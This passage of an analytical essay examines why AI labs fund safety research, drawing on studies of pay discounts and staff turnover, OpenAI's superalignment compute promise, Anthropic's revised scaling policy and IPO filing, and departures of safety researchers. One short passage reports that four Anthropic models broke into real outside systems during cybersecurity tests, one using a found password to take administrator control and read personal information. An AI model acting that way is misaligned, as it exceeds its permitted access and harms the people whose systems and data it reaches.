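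The consultants had volunteered, so they may have been different from the start. Bode and colleagues therefore matched them with non-participants of the same age, sex, country, length of service and past performance. A staff survey also showed that the people keenest on the projects were more likely to be thinking of leaving, so the programme probably didn't attract only loyal staff. The researchers still claim only that the projects caused at least part of the difference. The benefit was weaker when a project lasted six months or more, and disappeared for consultants sent to distant emerging markets, some of whom said they had lost touch with the firm.

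A randomised test avoids the bias that comes from studying volunteers. In *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover*, Portocarrero and Burbano (2023) studied a Latin American bank that randomly assigned some new recruits to a day of social work during their induction. About ten months later, those assigned to the activity, including any who didn't attend, were roughly 50% less likely to have left than the other recruits. Survey answers suggested that the day had made them see the bank as fairer, which is similar to what Burbano found online. The result covers new employees at one company, and longer-serving staff may respond less strongly.

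In both studies the employees did the good works themselves, whereas most of the 500 people in the lab example would only know that the lab had a safety team. The evidence is therefore more relevant to letting engineers spend a few months on safety research than to paying for a separate team.

### When good works backfire

A social programme can also make staff behave worse. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people in a field experiment and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer did good works. The published version reports an increase of 24%, among more than 1,500 workers. List and Momeni attribute the shirking to moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to do something bad afterwards.

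John List also worked on the data-entry experiment, which had nearly the opposite result. Telling workers that the day's client was a charity cut the time they took over each task by 24% and their idle time by 43%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Other research has also found that good works make online workers more honest, so it isn't clear which effect is more common. The workers who shirked were gig workers on Mechanical Turk, according to Chicago Booth, and had little to lose by annoying an employer they would never deal with again.

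Moral licensing could take a different form at a lab. A capabilities researcher who takes pride in the company's safety team might feel less need to be careful, or less guilty about working on something dangerous. The researcher would still be content, so the lab's talent motive for funding safety research would be just as strong, but the safety team would be doing less good than it seemed.

### When companies stopped paying for science

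Large companies have cut research before when it stopped paying. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, 2018) followed large American companies from 1980 to 2006 and found that their scientists published less over time in a range of industries. It also estimated that the value investors placed on a company's scientific research fell, while the value they placed on its patents held steady.

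The decline coincided with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. Science had not become less useful for making inventions. A company that makes fewer kinds of product has fewer chances to use an unexpected discovery, so it gains less from its own laboratory, even if the discovery is worth just as much to the world.

These are correlations over a period when much else about business changed, so they can't prove that companies cut science because its private value had fallen. They still give some reason to doubt that companies will keep funding research to attract talent. If other scientists were as willing as Stern's biologists to accept lower pay in order to do science, these companies could have hired them for less, yet they cut much of their science anyway. A pay discount lowers the cost of research, but a company that no longer wants the research can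 save more by not employing the researchers.

Arora and colleagues found little sign that companies were simply keeping more of their results secret. Secrecy would better explain Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which restrict what outsiders see without necessarily reducing the research. A lab that cut its own research could still use safety techniques developed elsewhere, as the companies in the study kept patenting inventions that drew on other people's science.

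### From other workers to AI researchers

The estimated value of the talent motive depends heavily on which study is used. For 500 staff who could each earn $1 million elsewhere, the 4% discount within Swedish industries would save a lab $20 million a year, and Stern's 20% would save $100 million. The lower figure is probably a better starting point for engineers, because it reflects the conduct of the whole company and comes from employers that compete with each other. Stern's figure is more relevant to safety researchers, who would lose the chance to publish by moving to a more secretive lab.

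Neither percentage comes from people who earn anything like $1 million. In the Swedish data, the wealthiest fifth of men were slightly less likely than the poorest fifth to work in green industries, which gives little support to the idea that rich people give up more pay for their principles because they can afford to. But Burbano's best-rated workers gave up the most, and the employees whom the consultancy's projects helped to retain were strong performers. A lab might therefore get its largest pay discounts from the people it most wants, though the evidence on pay comes from a task that paid a few cents.

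Shares complicate pay comparisons because they can make up most of an AI researcher's pay. Suppose one lab offers $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares, and a safer lab offers the same salary with $600,000 in shares. Someone who joins the safer lab seems to have accepted 10% less pay. But if its shares then rise by half while the other lab's stay flat, that person ends up with $1.2 million instead of $1 million. An outsider can't tell whether the researcher accepted less pay for the sake of safety or expected the safer lab's shares to rise, and a survey of salaries would show no difference between the two labs.

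Owning shares can also change what staff want. A researcher with $20 million in shares who expects a safety delay to reduce the company's value by 1% would expect to lose $200,000, twice the discount in the example. Some would accept that loss, and some might think avoiding a scandal would help the share price more than an early release. The hourly data-entry workers faced no such conflict, so we can't tell from their answers how many AI researchers would support the delay.

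The retention figures are probably the hardest to apply to AI labs. Labs can require staff to stay several years before they own all their shares, which discourages them from leaving, whatever they think of the safety team. Once they own the shares, they may be rich enough to resign over a disagreement that a junior bank employee would have to tolerate. There are also only a few thousand such researchers, and a lab may care much more about keeping twenty of them than about average retention.

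## What the companies themselves say and commit to

Studies of biologists and data-entry workers can show that some people give up pay to work for an employer they approve of, but not that AI labs fund safety research to attract such people. The executives who set the budgets have occasionally talked about why they fund it, and some have made promises that outsiders could later compare with what the company did.

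### Amodei's race to the top

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei described a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which one lab sets an example that pushes the others to behave better. His main example was interpretability. Anthropic had put its co-founder Chris Olah and one of its first teams to work on it, and for three or four years the research had no commercial use. But Amodei said that interpretability "is often a draw" for people who join, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He said those companies soon have interpretability teams too.

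Amodei said some rivals followed Anthropic because its work inspired them, and others because no company wants to look like the irresponsible one. He added that this copying takes away Anthropic's competitive advantage, so it has to come up with something new.

The example of two labs bidding for one engineer leads to the same prediction, but in Amodei's account rivals take time to catch up. A lab that saves $50 million a year on pay while it has the only such programme would save $150 million if its rivals took three years to catch up, and $25 million if they took six months. A lab that funds safety research to attract staff therefore has a reason to keep starting new kinds of research, since only the new ones set it apart.

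Amodei's story flatters Anthropic, and his listeners included potential recruits. It also oversimplifies the history. Olah had worked on interpretability at Google and then led research on it at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so neither company first learned of it from Anthropic. Amodei gave no figures for how many people joined Anthropic because of interpretability. The website The State of AI describes one recruit, Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and found the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. Amodei's admission that the advantage wears off is probably the most believable part of the interview, because it does not help Anthropic recruit.

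### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, inviting strong machine-learning researchers to apply even if they had never worked on safety. A large supply of chips is one of the best things a lab can offer such people.

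The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that supplied 100 units a year and the company's total then doubled annually, OpenAI would have 1,500 units over four years, and the superalignment team would get 80 of them, or about 5%. In the fourth year, the team's share would be 2.5%.

The team seems to have received even less than this reading implied. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its computing budget never came close to 20%. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it.

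OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into the rest of its research. In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. He did not define safety efforts. If the term covers filters that stop customers misusing ChatGPT, OpenAI could keep the new promise without giving any computing resources to the problem the original promise was meant to address.

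A vague promise of this kind can attract applicants, who can't check it until they are hired. They can then find out within weeks by asking for chips. Outsiders took ten months to find out, and did so only because employees talked. If OpenAI had set the budget only to attract and keep talent, it should have tried harder to satisfy the team, since losing both of the team's leaders was embarrassing. It may have expected them to stay anyway, or decided that the chips were more useful elsewhere.

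### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's best-known commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. It hoped other labs would adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did within eight months.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors did not. Under the third version of the policy, it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

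Anthropic gave several reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else that the danger was real. Governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put the old policy's strictest safeguards in place without help from the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

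Kaplan's argument is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, which depends on rivals following a good example. The conflict is smaller if rivals copy only cheap measures. An interpretability team costs a lab tens of millions of dollars and attracts applicants, so a competitor has good reasons to start one. A pause could cost billions and would lose the lab customers to rivals that kept going. Copying can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires less if those competitors do less.

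A critic in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy with the company's valuation. Anthropic had the binding commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion. The critic doesn't claim that the higher valuation led Anthropic to drop it, and we can't tell from the dates alone, because competition, politics and the difficulty of testing models all became bigger factors over the same period.

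There is still an economic reason to expect such a pattern. A pause that cuts a company's value by 5% costs its owners $200 million if the company is worth $4 billion, and $19 billion if it is worth $380 billion. The benefit to recruitment doesn't grow nearly as fast. A young company can also gain immediate credit with applicants and officials by promising to stop at a point it doesn't expect to reach for years. So the original policy is weak evidence that Anthropic would have accepted the cost of a pause, and its removal is fairly good evidence that by 2026 the company was unwilling to pause alone.

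### What a prospectus can show

Anthropic has since had to describe itself to investors. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. OpenAI had also filed confidentially by then, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expected OpenAI to sell shares only in the following year, so investors had no public OpenAI filing to compare with Anthropic's.

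A speaker faces few consequences if an interview turns out to be misleading. But American law lets people who buy shares sue over a false statement or an important omission in a registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI emphasizes this difference, arguing that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand until the company had to repeat those claims under legal liability.

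Liability makes a company careful about leaving out risks but gives it hardly any reason to leave out remote ones, so readers can infer little from the list about how likely the company thinks each risk is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

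The wording of the risks in a company's filings can be more informative than the list of them. In 2021 an American appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described security problems as only a possibility when the company already knew of a serious one. Lawyers therefore pay attention to whether a company writes that a harm "may" happen or "has" happened, because writing that it has happened is close to an admission.

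### Political costs

On the regulatory motive, Anthropic states in its IPO filing that its public positions, values, policy advocacy and executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract," criticism from influential politicians (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The filing doesn't name Donald Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

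Anthropic says the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts. It also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action", including enforcement that rivals in a similar position might not face. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often warn investors about regulatory changes, particularly when they do business with the government. Companies less often attribute the risk to their own opinions.

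In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its stance on safety may make officials treat it worse, which is the opposite of what the regulatory motive assumes. But the warning is about what the company and its executives say in public. Nothing in the passages that Stanciuc reports suggests that officials object to interpretability research or tests for deception. A lab could do that research, stay out of politics and avoid most of the backlash. The filing is therefore good evidence that advocating regulation can lead officials in Washington to treat a lab worse, but much weaker evidence that safety research can.

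Anthropic also says that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue. A company interested only in the current administration's goodwill would presumably stop. Anthropic may be acting on conviction, or it may value its standing with employees, other governments or a future administration more than it fears this one, and the filing doesn't show which explanation is right.

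Anthropic's advocacy has also been selective. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53. After getting many of the amendments it had asked for to SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This record is consistent with a company wanting rules it can already meet, as DuPont did with the ban on CFCs, or with one that thought the first draft was bad law.

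### Reputation and staff

Anthropic's safety positions can raise or lower its sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might put off buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank, for example, might admire Anthropic for refusing to support mass surveillance but still hesitate to depend on a supplier the government has called a security risk.

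Careful testing also gives a lab more bad news to disclose than it would have had without the tests. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model used a password it had found, took administrator control and read someone's personal information.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes another warning, that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A research paper could be used the same way. If a lab publishes evidence that its models can deceive users, and such a deception later harms a customer, the customer's lawyers can cite the paper to show that the lab knew. This gives companies a reason, missing from the usual list of three motives, to do less of this research or at least publish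 less of it.

The political risk extends to hiring. Stanciuc lists worse treatment in visa decisions for Anthropic's staff among the consequences. The company's views on safety might attract a researcher from abroad but also lead the government to deny them a visa. The talent and regulatory motives normally both support spending on safety research, but here a public stance that helps with one could damage the other.

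The filing also describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no right to profits, so they take nothing from investors' dividends, and they allow votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and these employees can together use the shares to overrule the trust Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Staff at most companies have no such vote. Having one may attract people who care how a lab behaves, though their influence depends on the founders agreeing with them.

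### What the company is free to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders against those of the people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

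These arrangements let Anthropic's leaders spend money on safety that ordinary shareholders might prefer to keep, but don't oblige them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's stated purpose, so a member of the public harmed by its models couldn't sue it for neglecting that purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to overseeing a business but not very well suited to overseeing AI safety.

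Chakravorti complains that the prospectus covers only what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders. He has an interest in the comparison because he compiled a rival register of harms, but his description is fair and applies to prospectuses in general. The filing is also unusually relevant to the private return, because it includes harm to outsiders only if someone might sue, regulate or boycott the company over it.

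### Candid or cautious?

Reporters mostly found Anthropic's filing startling. Mills called it the first in modern history to go to such extremes, and Nolan highlighted its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says some of its own people share this fear. It also concedes that its models' abilities may improve faster than its safety measures, and that its success depends largely on having the best models.

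Mowshowitz read the same document as a toned-down version of what Anthropic usually says. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment failures as ordinary engineering problems. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

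They disagree largely because they are comparing the warning with different things. Any mention of human extinction is extraordinary compared with Meta's filing, but saying that AI "could pose" such a risk is mild compared with Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written before the full filing appeared, makes the best case that Anthropic does make sacrifices for safety. It argues that the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in the spring of 2026. It also notes that in the week of the draft filing, the company's Anthropic Institute called for the world to keep open the option of pausing frontier development, which investors were unlikely to welcome.

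This doesn't contradict Mowshowitz, who complains that Anthropic understates its willingness to pay, not that it has none. A company has a reason to understate it when selling shares, since buyers may see safety spending as money they won't get back, and a reason to exaggerate it when recruiting researchers. Anthropic's real willingness is probably somewhere between what Amodei tells podcast listeners and what its lawyers tell investors.

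Anthropic has consistently seemed willing to fund research teams and evaluators and express unpopular opinions on its own, but willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz reports that under a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will take the remaining steps only if the whole industry does. Kaplan gave much the same argument for dropping the promise to pause.

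## Data on staff flows between labs

Amodei gave no figures when he said that interpretability draws people to Anthropic. Two companies that track careers have since published figures for AI staff in general, and in both datasets Anthropic attracts and retains people better than its rivals.

### The two datasets

The newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information compiled in August 2026 to study 20,900 people at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki counted scientists, several kinds of engineer, and "members of technical staff", a title some labs give to nearly all their technical employees. It left out managers, executives, interns and people who deal with customers. Zeki's main measure is how many people a company hires for each one who leaves.

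The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, relies on what people write on their LinkedIn profiles. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire also calculated the share of all recruits, not only engineers, who were still at each company after two years.

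| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) doesn't update the retention figures, so these cover people who joined in 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic was far smaller.

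DeepMind kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic did, yet it lost nearly eleven engineers to Anthropic for each one it gained from it. SignalFire cautioned that some of this imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

### How growth can look like loyalty

Ten times as many engineers can move from one lab to another as move the other way, even when engineers at both are equally content and nobody prefers either lab. Suppose a large lab has 5,000 engineers, a small lab has 500, and 10% of the engineers at each leave every year. The large lab loses 500 people and the small lab loses 50. Both labs hire 500 people this year, which only replaces the leavers at the large lab but nearly doubles the small one. Because the labs have the same number of openings, suppose also that a fifth of each lab's leavers go to the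 other. Then 100 engineers move from the large lab to the small one, and ten move the other way.

Size alone doesn't produce this result. If Small hired only to replace its 50 leavers, it would have a tenth as many openings as Large, and 2% of Large's leavers would end up at Small instead of 20%, so ten people would move in each direction.

More generally, if leavers spread themselves among employers according to how many people each is hiring, the ratio of moves between two labs is

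(hires per departure at the lab that gains) / (hires per departure at the lab that loses)

With Zeki's figures, this formula gives a rough estimate of what SignalFire's ratios would be if nobody had a preference. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives 22 divided by 5.7, or about 4 to 1, which is about half the actual ratio of 8 to 1. For DeepMind, it gives 22 divided by 2, or 11 to 1, almost exactly what SignalFire found. That match is probably luck, because the 2 comes from the summer of 2026. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people per departure, which would predict a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

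What remains unexplained for OpenAI may not be due to safety research either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and people who have left a company are unlikely to go back.

Hires per departure is itself a mixture of growth and loyalty. If a company's staff grows by a share g in a year, and a share q of those who were there at the start leave, then

hires per departure = 1 + g / q

If 2025 was a typical year for growth, Anthropic lost about 7% of its technical staff and OpenAI about 21%. If Anthropic had grown at DeepMind's rate of 27% and still lost 7%, it would have hired fewer than five people per departure instead of 22. Growth accounts for most of the gap in hires per departure between Anthropic and DeepMind, but OpenAI still seems to lose people at nearly three times Anthropic's rate. SignalFire's retention figures imply a smaller difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, with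 yearly losses of about 11% and 18%.

Removing the effect of growth may also remove part of what we want to measure, because a lab can't more than double its staff every year unless plenty of good people want to work there. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of people offered a technical job at Anthropic accepted it.

Other companies show the same dependence on hiring volume. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced moves between companies from 2010 to 2022 in a database of about 535 million employment records. They estimated that an American company that had previously attracted ten times as many AI workers as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times as many in other jobs. They note that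 this could reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are, as well as the benefit of having hired people before. On average, 27% of the most central American employers of AI staff lost that status from one year to the next, compared with less than 10% for other kinds of work. DeepMind's fall from a dominant position is therefore less unusual than it looks.

### Shares, chips and a place in the race

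Anthropic's shares gave people a strong reason to join in 2026. The company was worth $380 billion in February and $965 billion by June, Fortune reported. By August it was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Someone who received $1 million of shares in February would have held about $2.5 million in June, before allowing for newly issued shares. That gain is far larger than the $100,000 pay discount in the earlier example. The prospect of an IPO explains SignalFire's older figures less well, although people who joined in 2023 may also have hoped to get rich.

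Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that others fear automation will soon make their skills less valuable. It also cites a source who said Amodei was worried about recruits coming to Anthropic for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* responds that Anthropic pays the most. Anthropic may still be getting a pay discount, since it might have to pay even more if it had no safety programme.

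Anthropic tries to select for commitment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes an interview in which a candidate had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. If such questions work, Anthropic keeps its staff partly because it turns away the people most likely to leave. That would fit the talent motive, since the people it hires would presumably mind if the safety work stopped. But candidates can guess the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI labs.

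SignalFire explained Anthropic's high retention differently in its two 2025 reports. In May it credited researchers' freedom, flexible working and Claude's popularity with developers, and didn't mention safety. In July it named Anthropic's mission as the main reason people stay. An Anthropic recruiter helped with the July report, so it is closer to a company statement than to independent evidence.

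Meta's hiring campaign in 2025 allows a better comparison, because one company was making large offers to people at several labs. Fortune (2025) reported signing bonuses of $100 million and at least seven acceptances from OpenAI. Amodei said that far fewer people had accepted from Anthropic than from other companies. OODA Loop notes that he also refused to match the offers, so those who stayed did so without a pay rise, as we would expect if they accepted a pay discount to work there. However, Amodei had an incentive to advertise his staff's loyalty, and the number of acceptances means little unless we know how many offers Meta made at each lab. Staff who correctly expected Anthropic's shares to rise also had a financial reason to refuse.

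A shortage of chips has led some people to leave Google. Researchers there compete for computing power with the teams improving Gemini and with paying cloud customers, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). In 2024 a large training run delayed some research projects by about three months. DeepMind offered one researcher more computing power to stay, but she left to start a company and obtained a similar amount elsewhere. She valued being able to use it without asking permission. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds that Google sells the same scarce chips to Anthropic.

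Departures over computing power are hard to separate from departures over safety, because safety teams need computing power too. Members of OpenAI's superalignment team who left after failing to get the computing power they had been promised could truthfully have given either the shortage or the company's attitude to safety as their reason.

Nolan interviewed five current and former DeepMind employees about the recent departures. They mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, poor morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best released model trailed those of several competitors. None of the five gave safety as a reason for the departures. Where people went doesn't suggest that safety was decisive either. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14%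 to OpenAI, and few people would choose Meta for its safety research.

Companies' efforts to keep staff also distort the retention figures. Nolan (2025) noted in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was reportedly using contracts that stopped some researchers from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months, on full pay. Someone waiting out that period might still list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn, which would make its retention look better than it was. OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, and $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop staff from leaving for Sutskever's new company.

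### DeepMind's publication rules

Freedom to publish is easier to study than most of these explanations, because DeepMind reduced it. The company put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published at all, according to the *Financial Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that DeepMind blocked papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors, and some that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, for fear of seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some people gave the rules as their direct reason for leaving.

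The biologists in Stern's study accepted roughly 17% less pay from employers that let them do public science, so taking away that freedom should work rather like a pay cut. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026, but in between Google also merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and concentrated both on Gemini while rivals raised their offers. If the rules were an important cause, the ratio should have fallen faster after DeepMind introduced them than before, but two figures three years apart can't show whether it did.

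A comparison within DeepMind avoids some of these problems, since the embargo applied to generative AI but not to fields such as robotics. Specialists in large language models and systems that handle images as well as text made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months, but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. We would expect this pattern if the publication rules drove people away. But rivals were also bidding hardest for language-model specialists while DeepMind expanded its robotics work, which we would expect to produce the same pattern.

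If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it would have ended the year with more language-model specialists than it started with. For every 100 people who left, 19 of them language-model specialists, 200 would have joined, 31 of them in that field.

Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had left the lab. Nolan calls these heavy losses. Spread over five years, they come to about 11% a year, close to the 12% that SignalFire's retention figure implies for DeepMind's recruits in general.

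People who left mainly to publish would presumably have gone somewhere that publishes more. OpenAI hardly fits that description, since the former employee said most of its safety work was never published. Zeki's founder says that an unusually large number of leavers started their own companies, where they can make their own rules. They may have wanted to publish, but they may equally have wanted chips or a bigger share of the profits.

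For safety researchers, a publication rule can be a safety problem as well as a career problem. DeepMind's rules, for example, discourage work such as a paper showing how to make Gemini misbehave. Someone who resigned over such a rule would probably be both defending academic freedom and protesting about safety.

### Counting safety researchers

Neither dataset reports on safety researchers separately. The clearest count of safety departures concerns OpenAI in 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, says that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left by August. The group therefore lost about 14 people in eight months, compared with the four or so expected at the 18% yearly loss implied by SignalFire's figures.

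The numbers are approximate, and Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He had resigned that April and was openly critical of the company. OpenAI had also closed the superalignment team in May, so some people may have left because their project had ended. Even so, ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Fourteen people are less than 0.1% of the number Zeki tracks, so a lab could lose half its safety researchers without visibly changing figures like Zeki's.

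*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in which safety-minded people leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. It gives no rates, so the pattern could appear partly because people who resign over safety are more likely to give their reasons publicly than people who leave for a better salary.

Researchers could get better counts by searching job titles and descriptions for words such as "alignment" and "interpretability", as Li and colleagues did with keywords for AI jobs. They could then compare how often safety staff and other engineers leave the same lab in the same year. Both groups would own shares in the same company, so equity could not easily explain a difference in how often they leave. The method would miss many people whose profiles say only "member of technical staff", as well as safety-minded staff in capabilities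 research.

The labs' recruitment records probably hold the best evidence about those staff. An acceptance rate of 88% doesn't show what people turned down. If Anthropic published the competing offers, with shares valued on the day of each decision, economists could repeat Stern's comparison and estimate how much pay people gave up to work there. They would still have to ask candidates whether safety was the reason.

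In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which also created a useful test. If the promise had been keeping people at the company, departures should have increased in the following months, particularly among staff who had joined because of it, even though Anthropic's fast-rising shares were making it more expensive to leave. Zeki's figure for Anthropic covers 2025, before the change. A quarterly series like the one Zeki compiled for DeepMind would show whether departures rose.

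## Where safety researchers went and why they left

Company-wide figures show that Anthropic gains people from its rivals, but not why anyone moved. Some people who changed jobs have given their reasons in public. Their accounts can show that people move for a particular reason, and sometimes how that happens, but not how often.

The evidence a researcher's move provides about the talent motive depends on where the researcher went and who made the decision. A lab benefits from its safety work when someone joins because of it, but no lab benefits when someone gives up on the labs altogether. When a lab fires safety researchers or reorganises their teams, its managers presumably accept that some of those researchers' colleagues may leave too.

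| Person | Date | Move | Reason given, or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | 2020–21 | OpenAI to found Anthropic | Wanted to pursue their own approach to safety |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI to Anthropic | Safety came second to products |
| John Schulman | Aug 2024 | OpenAI to Anthropic | Wanted to focus on alignment |
| Miles Brundage | Oct 2024 | OpenAI to independent policy work | Wanted more freedom to publish |
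| Joe Carlsmith | Nov 2025 | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | Wanted to help shape Claude's character |
| Mrinank Sharma | Feb 2026 | Left Anthropic | Hard to act on one's values |
| Zoë Hitzig | Feb 2026 | Left OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Johannes Heidecke | July 2026 | Left OpenAI | Company merged safety with research |
| Joe Benton | Aug 2026 | Anthropic to METR | Labs need outside checks |
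| Jacob Coxon | Sept 2026 | Left Anthropic | Labs are racing to build superintelligence |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni | About Oct 2026 | OpenAI fired them | Disputed |
| David Robinson | Oct 2026 | Left OpenAI | Careless culture |

### Leaving for a lab with a better safety record

The departures that led to Anthropic were probably OpenAI's most damaging loss of safety-minded staff. Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model, left around the same time, and together they founded a company that they said would put safety first. Amodei told Fridman that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. He denied that the group had left because it objected to selling AI.

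In the earlier example of a lab with 500 safety-minded staff, each departure cost $2 million. This group built a competitor worth $965 billion by June 2026. OpenAI didn't lose that whole sum, and nobody in 2020 could have foreseen it, but a few departures can evidently cost a lab far more than the average. A larger safety budget might not have kept this group at OpenAI, which already employed safety researchers and lost some of them in the split. Leaving also gave the founders control of a company, which OpenAI was unlikely to offer them.

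Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is a clearer case of support for safety research affecting where a researcher works. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint about what had happened to OpenAI's "safety culture". Anthropic gave him a similar job within weeks.

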